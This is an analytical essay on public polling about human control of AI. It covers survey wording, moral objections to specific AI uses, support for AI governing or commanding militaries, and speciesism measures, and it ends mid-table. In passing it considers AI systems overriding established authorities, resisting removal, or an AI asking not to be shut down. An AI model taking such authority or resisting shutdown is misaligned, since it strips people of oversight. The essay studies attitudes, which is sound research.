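Asking people whether they would accept a downside of regulating AI is a weak test of their support if they see that downside as a benefit. Quinnipiac found 86% support for safety standards that might slow AI development, and King and Gavazzi (2026), in *Ohioans don't want AI to control us*, found that 71% of 501 Ohio adults wanted the government to regulate AI to prevent harm even if doing so slowed innovation. But 64% of Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too quickly, and they may welcome a slowdown. A harder test would ask people to give up something most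 of them want, such as earlier treatments for cancer.

The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. If voters saw the AI Policy Institute's questions in the published order, they considered six about safety reviews and standards before they reached the statements about control. Two of those six mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, so these dangers would have been fresh in voters' minds.

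Many people also answer these questions without knowing much about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 53% said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about it. This does not seem to have inflated concern, since 70% of those who knew hardly anything were very or somewhat concerned about AI, compared with 79% to 83% of those who said they knew more. But people without a settled view may be influenced more by a question's wording. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, voters leaned against using AI in warfare in general, yet more supported than opposed using it to process targeting data in Iran. They distinguished between AI as an analytical tool and AI as a decision-maker. Specific questions do not always reduce opposition, though. Rutgers found that 45% to 54% of Americans would not allow AI any part in certain high-stakes decisions.

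Sponsors with a position choose which questions to ask, and some know in advance which phrases appeal to people. Engagious (2026) describes a "compelling narrative" for AI safety rules that worked with men and women of both ideologies in message testing in August. The narrative includes a requirement that companies have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis. The 86% who agreed with a guaranteed off switch may therefore have been responding partly to an attractive phrase. Sponsors with other causes get different headlines, such as Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), which comes from a survey conducted with StoppingSocialism.com.

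The AI Policy Institute says it avoids questions designed to push people toward an answer. It also reports that when it commissioned the pollster YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023, the results were close. That is reassuring about the institute's sample, which came from online panels that people had volunteered to join, but it doesn't test the wording, which YouGov reused.

AP-NORC's poll is a better check because it recruits its panel by random sampling and asked about human control in different words. About eight in ten people still rated it highly. A large majority of Americans almost certainly want humans to control AI, and the biases mainly make it harder to tell whether the true figure is 70% or 85%.

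### When control competes with other concerns

Losing human control looks like a less dominant worry when pollsters ask people to compare their worries about AI. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reports that voters who had to choose leaned toward worrying more about AI disrupting the economy than about AI falling out of human control. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity.

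Few voters treat AI as a leading political issue either. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Of those polled, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely but did not list AI.

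How much people worry about a threat depends on how likely it seems as well as on how bad it would be. Parents may spend far more time worrying about the rent than about kidnappers, but none of them would sell a child to pay it. Similarly, a voter who thinks a loss of control is unlikely could name the economy as the bigger worry and still refuse every offer to give up control. The answers therefore don't show that people care about human control less than they claim, or that they would give it up for a healthy economy. The question about AI and the economy would be more informative if it offered a trade, such as accepting a 10% chance of losing control of AI to prevent a deep recession.

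The comparisons do show that many people care about *which* humans are in control. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, adults ranked technology companies fourth among those who should determine how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. Yet the AI Policy Institute's statement about AI smarter than humans requires only that companies demonstrate control, so a voter could agree with it and still strongly object to a handful of executives controlling such a system.

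This might mean that people want human control only when suitable humans have it. Or they might absolutely refuse both rule by executives and rule by AI, for separate reasons. A pollster could distinguish these explanations by asking people to choose between a trustworthy AI system and a company they distrust, but these polls did not include that choice.

### Which questions could detect a sacred value

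A poll question can detect a sacred value only if it asks people to give the value up in exchange for something. Few of the questions in these polls ask people to give anything up or offer them anything in return.

| Question | Would humans give up control? | What would they get for it? |
|---|---|---|
| How important is it to keep AI under human control? (AP-NORC) | No | Nothing |
| Should there be a guaranteed off switch? (AI Policy Institute) | No | Nothing |
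| Should companies wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can control it? (AI Policy Institute) | No | Nothing |
| Guardrails or a ban? (AI Policy Institute) | No, both are meant to keep it | Nothing |
| Should AI companies have to meet safety standards, even if that slows AI? (Quinnipiac) | No, though refusing would mean weaker oversight | Faster development |
| Should companies build superintelligent AI? (Bryson Gillette) | Most respondents expected so | Nothing stated |
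| Would you take a job with an AI supervisor? (Quinnipiac) | Yes, over their daily tasks | Nothing |
| If AI were proven better at reading medical scans, whom would you rely on? (Quinnipiac) | Yes, if they relied on AI alone | Greater accuracy |

The last two findings come from Quinnipiac's March poll and concern control over particular decisions, not over humanity's future. Quinnipiac asked people whether they would take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules. 80% were unwilling and 15% were willing. The question didn't specify a salary, so we can't tell how many of the 80% would have taken the job for twice their current pay.

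Quinnipiac's question about medical scans comes closest to testing whether people treat human control as non-negotiable, because its premise is that the AI tool has been proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% would then rely on AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributed the wish for a human second opinion to a lack of trust in AI. But people who fully trusted the tool could also have wanted one. Suppose the AI tool misses 5% of tumors and a radiologist misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 0.5%. Two readers might also raise more false alarms, but a patient who cared only about finding tumors would choose both. The 81% could therefore keep a human involved without giving anything up.

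The 14% chose the reading that the question described as less accurate, and declined to add the more accurate one. Some of them may not have believed that anyone could prove AI was more accurate, and so rejected the premise rather than the trade-off. Others may have accepted the premise and still wanted a human. Quinnipiac did not ask whether a larger advantage would have persuaded them, such as a tool that missed one tumor in a thousand when doctors missed one in ten.

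## Objections to AI that survive the promise of better results

Some of the 14% who wanted a human alone to read their scans may have objected on principle. One way to find out is to ask people who oppose a use of AI whether they would still oppose it if it proved safe and beneficial. Suppose two people want courts to stop using AI to draft rulings, one because it invents precedents and the other because they think only a human should judge a human. A system that never invented precedents would satisfy only the first person.

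The question sets practical objections aside, as a subordinate settlement does by guaranteeing that humans are safe and provided for. Researchers have asked thousands of people, mostly Americans, versions of this question about particular uses of AI.

### How many people object whatever the results

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including AI-generated art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed each use. Most opponents said their views would not change even if AI proved beneficial. Most also showed two other signs of moral conviction: the amount of AI use made little difference to their objection, and they thought the use was wrong whatever the local customs.

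The share of people who are absolutists is the share who oppose a use multiplied by the share of opponents who would not change their minds. "Most" could mean anything above half, so the table shows several possible values. The first and last rows use the lowest and highest levels of opposition in the study, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Share of the public opposed | If 51% of opponents are absolutists | If 75% are | If 95% are |
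|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 25% | 13% | 19% | 24% |
| 44% | 22% | 33% | 42% |

Absolutists are a minority of the public for every use in the study, because no use had more than 44% of people against it. For the least popular use, they could make up about a fifth to two-fifths of the public.

Opponents who disregard AI's risks and benefits may not be in the majority for every use. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered four uses, and such opponents were in the majority for only three: art, companionship and legal AI. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, who worked on the research, stresses in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, that the people who moralize AI are a minority, however loud.

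The researchers also measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used about as much moral language as those about genetically modified food and vaccines, and their use of it rose sharply after the launches of DALL-E, an image generator, and ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence of absolute objections than the surveys are, because a headline can use moral language about a fault that a better algorithm might not have, such as unfairness in hiring.

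### One general objection or many separate ones

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people who moralized one use of AI tended to moralize the others as well. They used structural equation models, which test whether a few hidden causes can account for many answers, and a single factor fitted best. These objections need not have gone together, since someone who thinks AI companions make people lonelier has no obvious reason to oppose legal software. The researchers concluded that people have a general moral reaction to AI and do not assess the risks and benefits of each use separately.

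That is plausible, but a single factor could have other causes. Anger at AI companies would make people's answers about AI art and AI legal tools correlate, and so would a habit of choosing the most extreme option. A single factor also doesn't mean that people object to every use equally, just as someone who is afraid of heights may fear both ladders and cliffs but fear cliffs more.

People who moralized AI usually gave practical reasons for their opposition, so it is hard to identify absolutists from what they say. An opponent might complain first about how much water data centers use and then about errors, and after hearing that both problems have shrunk, say that people should do their own work. The first two reasons could still have been sincere, since a person can object to AI for several reasons at once. Asking whether the person would object to a safe and beneficial version addresses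 all the practical reasons together.

For *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people about ten possible AI systems. About half the participants considered AI in jobs such as lawyer, elementary school teacher and telemarketer, and the rest considered personal health tools, from medical advice to healthier recipes. Participants said whether each system should be developed, explained why, and named a condition that would change their minds.

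The researchers then used an AI model to sort the explanations into cost-benefit reasons, such as saving time, and rule-based reasons, such as the belief that handing a task to a machine is wrong in itself. Rule-based reasons were more common when people rejected a system. Some participants said certain roles need a human for empathy or personal interaction.

This sorting may miss absolutists who give practical reasons. It may also mislabel some people as absolutists, since "a teacher needs empathy" could be a prediction that children would learn less from a machine. The question about conditions doesn't resolve this, because it was worded as if everyone had a condition. Opponents had to complete a sentence saying that the system should be developed "if" something were true. People who would never accept the system had to write that they wouldn't or make up a condition they did not mean.

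### The jobs people would keep for humans

*Performance or Principle* (Friis and Riley, 2025) covered a much wider range of work. In the study, 2,357 American adults rated samples drawn from 940 occupations, for 23,570 ratings in all. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants rated each occupation twice, first with AI as it is today, then with AI that does the job better than humans and costs less. The researchers also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI in a job is inherently wrong whatever the benefits.

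The public already supported automating 30% of occupations. With better and cheaper AI, support rose to 58%. Another 12% were off limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. If all of those are among the 42% of occupations that people would not automate even then, the 940 occupations divide as follows:

| Public view of automating the occupation | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
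| Supports it already | 30% | 282 |
| Supports it once AI is better and cheaper | 28% | 263 |
| Does not support it even then, but it is not off limits | 30% | 282 |
| Off limits | 12% | 113 |

Friis and Riley conclude that resistance in most occupations is about performance, but the third row is a reason for some caution. Of the 70% of occupations that people would not automate today, two-fifths became acceptable to automate once AI was better and cheaper. A slightly larger share did not, even though people did not find automating them repugnant enough to rule it out. Support for automating those jobs may have risen too, but not enough to make it acceptable. Participants may also have worried about the people who hold them. AI that is better and cheaper than a human worker is a greater threat to that worker's income, so this wording leaves that practical objection in place and may even strengthen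 it.

Clergy had the highest repugnance score, at 5.91 out of 7, and some religious teaching also reserves that role for humans. Childcare workers scored 5.86, marriage and family therapists 5.64, administrative law judges and hearing officers 5.62, and athletes 5.52. File clerks had the lowest score, 2.17.

People probably have different reasons for keeping these jobs human. People watch a footrace to see how fast humans can run, so a robot sprinter would defeat the purpose. Parents may want someone who can love their child. Of the five, only the judges and hearing officers exercise government power, and their high score is the study's closest evidence of an objection to being ruled by AI.

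The scores for single occupations are rough because each is based on about 25 people (23,570 ratings across 940 occupations). The order of the top five could easily change in a new sample, but the gap between clergy and file clerks is too large to be due to chance. The averages also don't show how many people would refuse AI on any terms. The 12% is a share of occupations, and the share of Americans who would keep at least one job human whatever the benefits could be far higher.

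Because each person gave two ratings, participants who noticed that the AI had improved may have guessed that the researchers expected more support the second time. That would exaggerate the rise from 30% to 58%, but it would also make the resistance in the other occupations more convincing, because people held to it despite the hint.

Few people objected to AI as an assistant. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, a paper from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports 94–96% support for AI as a tool that helps human workers. Similarly, Quinnipiac found that 81% wanted both AI and a human to read their scans. Many people apparently accept a priest drafting sermons with a chatbot but would be appalled by a chatbot hearing confession.

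### How much of the objection is about risk and benefit

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's views of risks and benefits are enough to predict which uses of AI they reject, as they should be if opposition were only about results. The study asked 589 Americans to consider 12 uses each, from a set of 100. For each use, they ticked whether it was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

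Risk and benefit explained 69.6% of the variation in average acceptability among the 100 uses of AI, and adding the other three qualities raised this to 91.4%. Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was the least acceptable use, with an average rating of 1.31. Of those who rated it, 94% called it risky and only 8% called it beneficial, while 62% called it unnatural and 64% said it would reduce accountability.

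The published model allows a rough version of the "safe and beneficial" test. Among uses of AI by organizations, a use that everyone called risky scored 1.64 points lower than one that nobody did, other things being equal. A use that everyone called beneficial scored 1.05 points higher than one that nobody did. Now imagine that nobody saw any risk in AI control of nuclear launches and everybody saw a benefit. The predicted rating is

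1.31 + (0.94 × 1.64) + (0.92 × 1.05) ≈ 3.8

On this scale 4 is neutral, so even then people would on average find it slightly unacceptable.

This is only a projection from how people rated other uses. Participants did not rate a safe version, and the effect of benefit was not statistically significant for organizational uses. But the projection illustrates how people could still object to letting AI launch nuclear weapons even if the risk, which is the most obvious reason to object, were removed.

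The 91.4% probably overstates how well the five qualities explain people's judgments, because someone who already dislikes a use may tick every bad quality on the list. To guard against this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted each use and people who rejected it. The five qualities then explained 46.6% of the variation. The three extra qualities also reflect practical concerns as well as principle. Accountability and honesty have practical value, since mistakes are harder to correct when nobody has to answer for them.

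In a German study by Brauner and colleagues, by contrast, perceived risks and benefits almost fully explained how people valued 71 AI scenarios, according to Eriksson and colleagues. Those scenarios mainly described what AI might do and what would follow, whereas the American study asked about human decisions to use it. If this difference in wording explains the different results, it supports Baron and Spranca's view that protected values are rules about actions. People may welcome an outcome but still object to someone choosing to use AI to achieve it.

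### Machines that make life-and-death decisions

The belief that a machine should never decide to kill someone is one of the clearest candidates for a rule of this kind. To measure how far it extends, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries in January 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots*. Participants considered six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each set of three, AI supported human decisions in one use, acted with a human in the loop in another and acted on its own in the third.

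Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries. Support was lower for lethal uses of military AI than for other uses, and it fell as AI acted more independently. The researchers also asked whether people rejected lethal autonomy as morally unacceptable. If that principle shaped views of military AI in general, people who held it should have been less supportive of all its uses.

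People who objected on principle were less supportive of fully autonomous killing, but not broadly less supportive of the six uses taken together. The strongest predictor of overall support was believing that AI is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Many people who say that machines must never make life-and-death decisions apparently do not apply that rule to a machine that finds targets for a human to approve.

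This need not conflict with the single factor that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. In the nine-country survey, a general liking or disliking of AI carried over to military uses, as it carried over from art to legal tools in the American survey, but the belief about killing was more specific than that general attitude.

People can follow a rule this narrow and still lose the control it is meant to protect. An army could comply by having an officer approve every strike, even if the officer had ten seconds for each and no way to check the system's work. Jungherr and colleagues warn that time pressure and complexity can make military oversight "more formal than meaningful". People who consider the human role sacred might accept this arrangement without noticing that the officer decides very little.

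The survey also found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, contrary to the expectation that they would want less of it. The researchers suggest that some people may see military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, fear of AI could lead people to hand more decisions to it when they think a rival will do the same.

It is unclear how absolute the opposition to lethal autonomy is. People who call it morally unacceptable have endorsed a principle, but nobody asked them whether they would give up that principle for a benefit such as far fewer civilian deaths. Jungherr and colleagues cite earlier research by Horowitz and Maxey, who found that some people oppose autonomous weapons out of moral conviction, while others' opposition depends on how well the weapons would work.

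### Whether people act on these objections

The main doubt about all these surveys is that people risk nothing by saying "nothing would change my mind", and can even enjoy saying it because it makes them look principled. Baron and Leshner found that people gave up some absolute positions after spending a few minutes looking for exceptions. An opponent of AI companions who has never imagined one that prevents suicides may give up that position just as easily.

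In the last study in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, researchers invited participants from earlier surveys back to do a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. One group returned after 75 days and another after 573. Participants who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less.

If an average participant used AI ten times, and use fell by the same percentage with each standard deviation above average, someone one standard deviation above would use it about six times and someone two above about three times. People's earlier answers predicted whether they would pass up a benefit, in some cases more than a year and a half later, which is hard to explain if those answers were insincere.

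The result does not show that anyone would refuse to use AI however large the reward. A person with an absolute rule against using AI would not have used it three times. People who moralize AI may also use it less because they have less practice with it or doubt that it grades well, rather than on principle. Raising the reward in steps would help show whether a large enough one would overcome their reluctance.

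Even a sincere objection may weaken with familiarity. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, people with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable, though the correlation was modest (0.22). Much of it could arise because people who approve of AI use it more. But experience of a particular use was also associated with acceptance when an organization had introduced that use, and people often have no choice about such uses, since someone who objects to an AI system at the tax office still has to file a tax return. This makes it somewhat more likely that experience itself changes minds, although only a study that followed the same people over time could confirm it.

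### Objecting to a use and objecting to AI rule

All these studies concern what AI systems should do, and none asked who should be able to overrule them. A person can object absolutely to certain uses of AI without objecting to AI systems having final authority, and vice versa. Voters in a society under human authority could let AI systems teach, preach and judge. AI systems that held final authority could reserve all 113 or so off-limits occupations for humans and ban AI art and AI companions, which would respect most of the objections reported in these surveys while keeping humans subordinate.

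The surveys therefore cannot show what share of people would refuse an arrangement that made humans subordinate to AI. Absolutists about AI rule could outnumber absolutists about AI art, because far more is at stake. They could also be fewer, if many people mind an AI preacher more than a distant AI government. The single factor suggests that the same people tend to object to both, but Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues did not study AI rule.

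One of Eriksson and colleagues' questions did touch on who makes the final decision. People found it fairly acceptable (5.24 out of 7) for an organization to shut down an AI system that claims to be conscious and asks to keep existing. They evidently thought the decision belonged to the organization. But the question left out what anyone would lose by shutting the system down, so the answers do not show whether people would give up that power in exchange for something.

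Opposition to machines that decide to kill may be the most relevant of these objections, because governments normally have the final say over when to use force. If AI rulers left that decision to human police and soldiers, those humans could refuse to enforce the AI systems' orders, so the AI systems' authority would depend on the consent of the police and soldiers. If the AI systems made the decision themselves, anyone who believes that machines must never make life-and-death decisions would have a reason to reject the settlement, however generous its other terms.

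## Support for giving AI political authority

A few pollsters have asked directly whether AI should govern. Their questions come closer than any others in public polling to measuring support for a subordinate settlement. Large minorities say yes, though large majorities in other polls want humans to control AI.

### American voters under 40

The most drastic proposals come from a poll by Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. They surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 between October 31 and November 2, 2025. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the wording of three proposals, each with the condition "If AI continues to improve":

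| What an advanced AI system would control | Support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most public policy decisions | 41% | 15% | 34% | 10% |
| The rights of individuals and families | 36% | 18% | 38% | 9% |
| All of the world's largest militaries | 35% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Before the first proposal, voters read that "Many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of federal and state government officials". This gave them a reason to favor AI rule and implied that many others felt the same way, but the question gave no reason against it. A similar sentence about dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court preceded the second proposal. Rasmussen did not test a version without these sentences, so nobody knows how much support they added. The strong opposition is easier to trust because those voters had just read an argument for the other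 side.

According to Rasmussen Reports, Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, which sponsored the survey, called the results "stunning" and saw in them an "AI strong man mentality" among the young. The institute wants to warn the public about AI rule, so it had a reason to want a high number. That is a reason to be wary of the survey's wording, but not of the count of responses.

The age limit also matters, because support fell steeply with age within the sample, from 53% among voters aged 25 to 29 to 27% among those aged 35 to 39. If voters under 40 make up a third of the electorate and everyone older is as supportive as the 35-to-39 group, support among all voters would be about 32%. It would be lower if support keeps falling after 40.

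The three proposals drew surprisingly similar levels of support. Putting one AI system in command of the world's largest militaries is a far bigger step than letting it write tax policy, yet the military proposal had only six points less support. Many supporters were probably expressing a general attitude to AI or politics rather than weighing each proposal.

Strong opposition was highest for the military proposal, even though it at least offered something in return. Its "express purpose" was to reduce deaths in war, and saving lives should make the exchange look tragic instead of taboo. Voters may have doubted that the AI system would achieve its purpose, or they may have feared an AI army more than they valued the prospect of fewer deaths.

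### Trusting AI and wanting it to decide

The nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project has asked people around the world related questions in a series of online surveys called Global Dialogues. *How the World Lives with AI*, its summary of seven rounds with more than 6,000 people, reports that 37% agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, and 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The project's *Democracy and AI* adds that 28% thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

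*Democracy and AI* also reports that 58% thought AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. This is almost certainly a mix-up. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, the 58% figure is for trust, and Agnew, the project's research director, gives 37% as the share who thought AI could make better decisions.

Even the trust figure may not come from a direct comparison. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, an account of the fourth round, reports that 30% more people trusted their chatbot than trusted their representative, which suggests that people rated each separately. If so, the 58% could be just the share who trusted chatbots.

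Trusting a chatbot doesn't imply wanting it to govern, since people can ignore its advice or stop using it. In addition, 55% of respondents trusted chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies. People might be much less supportive of an AI government if they pictured a company running it.

In a later round, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community's decisions handled. Only 3.7% wanted an AI system to decide for them, while 49.7% wanted one that helped them understand the issues so that they could decide. Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions than their elected representatives. About nine in ten or more of those who agreed still preferred some other arrangement to having AI decide for them.

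Most people wanted a say themselves, and only 8.4% wanted a human to decide on their behalf, so the result was not purely a rejection of AI. Among the few who were happy to leave the decision to someone else, about three in ten chose AI.

In the same round, the project came closest to testing whether people oppose AI rule regardless of its consequences. It asked them to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence.

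The 65.8% figure is striking, but "accurately" is a strange word to apply to laws. A person could accept that an AI system predicts the effects of a tax perfectly and still expect it to choose the wrong tax or serve its owners. Participants were also not offered a large benefit, such as an end to poverty. They were recruited through the online platform Prolific, and 67% were under 35, so the figure is not an estimate for the world's population.

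At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with the explanation that humans should make the decisions because they are the ones affected, and AI is "not affected at all". This principle concerns who is entitled to decide, so it would still apply if AI made better decisions. But it depends on AI systems having nothing at stake. Some people who now rely on this argument might need another one in a settlement with AI systems that have their own goals.

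### Seven years of European surveys

IE University in Spain has surveyed Europeans about technology every year since 2019, but it has kept changing its questions about AI and government. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) reports that a quarter of respondents to the first survey preferred AI for important decisions about running their country. About a third did in the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* gives the sample size as 2,500 adults.

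Two years later, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* reported that 51% of Europeans favored reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm. The report's list of key findings calls this "replacing their parliamentarians", which overstates the result. The question did not specify how many seats the algorithm would get, so the remaining humans might have been able to outvote it. It also described an algorithm that would use people's data to "maximise your interests", which may have made it more appealing than their current representatives.

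Germans, Britons and the Dutch were the keenest on AI rule in 2019, but two years later most of them opposed it, while support in Spain reached 66%. Convictions about who should govern seldom change that much in two years, so the change in the question's wording is a likelier explanation. If so, many of these answers were not firm convictions. The later survey also found 60% of Americans opposed, which leaves about 40% in favor. That is close to Rasmussen's 41%, although IE University's proposal was milder and its sample was not limited to people under 40.

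IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* found that 21.2% of Europeans would trust an AI app to vote for them. The share was higher among those aged 18 to 24 (34.8%) and lower in Spain (10.5%).

The newest edition, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), covers 3,010 adults in ten countries and has no question about AI in government. The closest question is about authority at work. When asked to choose between a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes and a flawless AI boss, 90.3% of respondents chose the human, including at least 84% in every country. Unlike the question about parliament, this one required people to give up a flawless alternative if they wanted a human in charge. However, some workers may not want a flawless boss of any kind, because it would notice all their mistakes.

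### Whether AI decisions seem legitimate

People can want the result of a government decision without accepting that whoever made it had the right to decide. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment in which Starke and Lünich compared AI and human decision-makers in public administration. Participants considered AI less legitimate than humans overall. They objected less when AI supported human officials, but they consistently judged decisions by AI alone illegitimate.

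*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment on much more limited uses of AI. Some participants read about a government in which AI handled routine tasks and brought tangible benefits, while others read about one run entirely by humans. Reading about the AI version somewhat increased trust in government but weakened people's feeling of control. Only 23% of those who read about the benefits wanted the government to use AI more broadly.

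That result makes it harder to dismiss the wish for control as fear of bad outcomes, because participants felt the loss of control even though the outcomes were good. However, they did not refuse the benefits, and people can feel uneasy about an arrangement and still accept it.

### Does distrust of politicians explain the support?

The Heartland Institute and IE University both think people turn to AI because they have given up on politicians. Kendal describes their thinking as "how could it get any worse if we were to put AI in charge?" Diego Rubio, who directed the IE University research center behind the 2019 survey, linked its result to growing mistrust of governments.

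If this explanation is right, supporters of AI rule choose whichever seems less bad, human or AI government, and do not treat human authority as sacred. Their support might disappear if human government improved.

Some evidence fits this account. In the later Global Dialogues round, 48.7% of respondents said that a main obstacle to having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. In IE University's 2021 survey, Europeans ranked ending corruption first among steps that would improve their belief in democracy. They ranked electing a strong leader last, which doesn't suggest that they saw the algorithm as a strong leader. But these figures only show that disillusion and support for AI rule are both common, and the same people may not hold both views.

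The detailed results from Rasmussen Reports allow a more direct check, because the poll also asked about President Trump. Voters who strongly disapproved of the president had the most obvious reason to be unhappy with the people in power. They were the *least* likely to want AI to control public policy:

| View of President Trump | Support AI control of policy | Strongly oppose it |
|---|---|---|
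| Strongly approve | 57% | 24% |
| Somewhat approve | 48% | 25% |
| Somewhat disapprove | 51% | 24% |
| Strongly disapprove | 24% | 50% |

Approval of one president is an imperfect measure of trust in government. A devoted Trump supporter may despise Congress and federal agencies, and so favor a proposal that would take power from lawmakers. Voters who strongly disapproved of Trump were also much more liberal than the rest, and liberals were less supportive of the proposal (28%, against 55% of conservatives). Some voters may say yes to whatever a pollster asks, which would raise both approval of Trump and support for AI rule. Even with these caveats, the results don't support the prediction that the angriest voters will be the most in favor of AI rule.

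In a German study, *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (2023), König found that populists, who are defined largely by their distrust of political elites, seemed to oppose AI in political decision-making. Acceptance was higher only among people who thought anything that satisfies the public's preferences is fine. People more committed to liberal democracy were less supportive of AI, but only in high-level politics. This suggests that people's views on the purpose of democracy affect their support for AI more than their anger at politicians does.

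Distrust of politicians could also reduce support for AI rule. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* mentions 2024 research that found "trust transfer" between political leaders, local government and the AI systems that governments use. In practice, the politicians of the day would choose and install an AI ruler, and voters who loathe them may expect them to rig the system.

Distrust may still affect what people compare AI with. Between 25% and 51% favored AI when the alternative was politicians, compared with about 10% when it was a fallible human boss. When people could decide for themselves with AI's help, 3.7% wanted AI to decide. The questions differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove anything, but the pattern is what one would expect if people liked AI rule mainly as an alternative to politicians.

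### Power that could be taken back

None of these pollsters told people whether the transfer of power could be reversed. Voters in a democracy are used to dismissing their rulers, and many probably assumed they could dismiss an AI ruler too. Rasmussen's first proposal would have taken power from "most" lawmakers, and the rest might have been able to repeal the arrangement. A parliament could also vote to take back the seats it had given to an algorithm.

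Europeans seem to think AI in government needs their permission. In IE University's 2024 survey, 86.5% wanted governments to get citizens' approval before using AI for public services such as managing traffic and processing tax returns. They would presumably also want a say before AI was used in the legislature, although approving something beforehand is not the same as being able to undo it.

Two of the questions describe AI systems from which it would be harder to take authority back. An AI system that commanded every large military could ignore an order to step down, and one allowed to override "established rules or authorities" could override the authority that tried to remove it. Support was 35% for the first and 28% for the second. The supporters may be the people most willing to accept permanent AI rule, or they may not have thought about how AI rule would end.

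Someone who told Rasmussen they supported AI lawmakers could still regard humanity's final authority as sacred, if they thought of the AI system as serving voters who could remove it. The 41% may therefore overstate support for a settlement that makes humans subordinate to AI. But it may also understate that support, because such a settlement would guarantee people's safety and Rasmussen's proposals did not. Some people may have opposed the proposals only because they feared what an AI government would do to them.

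## How people rank humans against animals and machines, and how they judge human replacement

Some people who oppose AI rule may do so because they think humans matter more than machines. If a machine's interests count for less than a person's, putting the machine in charge may seem absurd or even insulting. But someone can think that humans matter most and still accept an AI government, as long as it governs for humans' benefit. How people rank humans therefore explains their views on AI rule only if those who rank humans higher also tend to want humans in charge. Psychologists have studied the ranking in detail, first with animals and more recently with robots.

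### Measuring speciesism

Speciesism means giving a being less moral weight because of its species, regardless of its mental capacities. Psychologists usually measure it with the six-item *Speciesism Scale* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019). People rate statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans" and "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Another statement is that chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, and disagreeing with it counts as speciesist.

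*The moral standing of animals* (2018), which introduced the scale, reports five studies. Scores differed a lot between people but were stable. They correlated with other forms of prejudice and predicted some real-world behavior.

Piazza (2026), in *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*, argues that the scale mostly measures approval of using animals rather than speciesism. The philosopher Peter Singer, who made the term famous, used it to mean failing to give equal weight to equal interests, such as the same amount of pain in a horse and a person. By Piazza's count, only the statement that animals "always count for less" comes close to this. The other five concern approval of using animals, for example in circuses. When researchers in Spain tested the scale, its scores correlated very highly with a measure of support for using animals.

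Applying the scale to AI rule would raise the same problem. "Count for less" is about rank, while "use animals however they want to" is about power. A researcher who adds the two together cannot tell whether people who rank humans higher also want humans to hold more power.

### When the animal is as clever as the human

Dilemmas separate rank from power better, because participants only choose whom to save. In *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022), participants chose between two individuals who urgently needed help when they could help only one. To test whether people put humans first because humans have more advanced minds, the researchers varied the individuals' mental capacities. In one study, 253 Americans imagined chimpanzees with human-level or higher mental capacities. In another, 559 Americans compared humans with monkeys or with an invented alien species.

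| Choice | Human first | Either | Non-human first |
|---|---|---|---|
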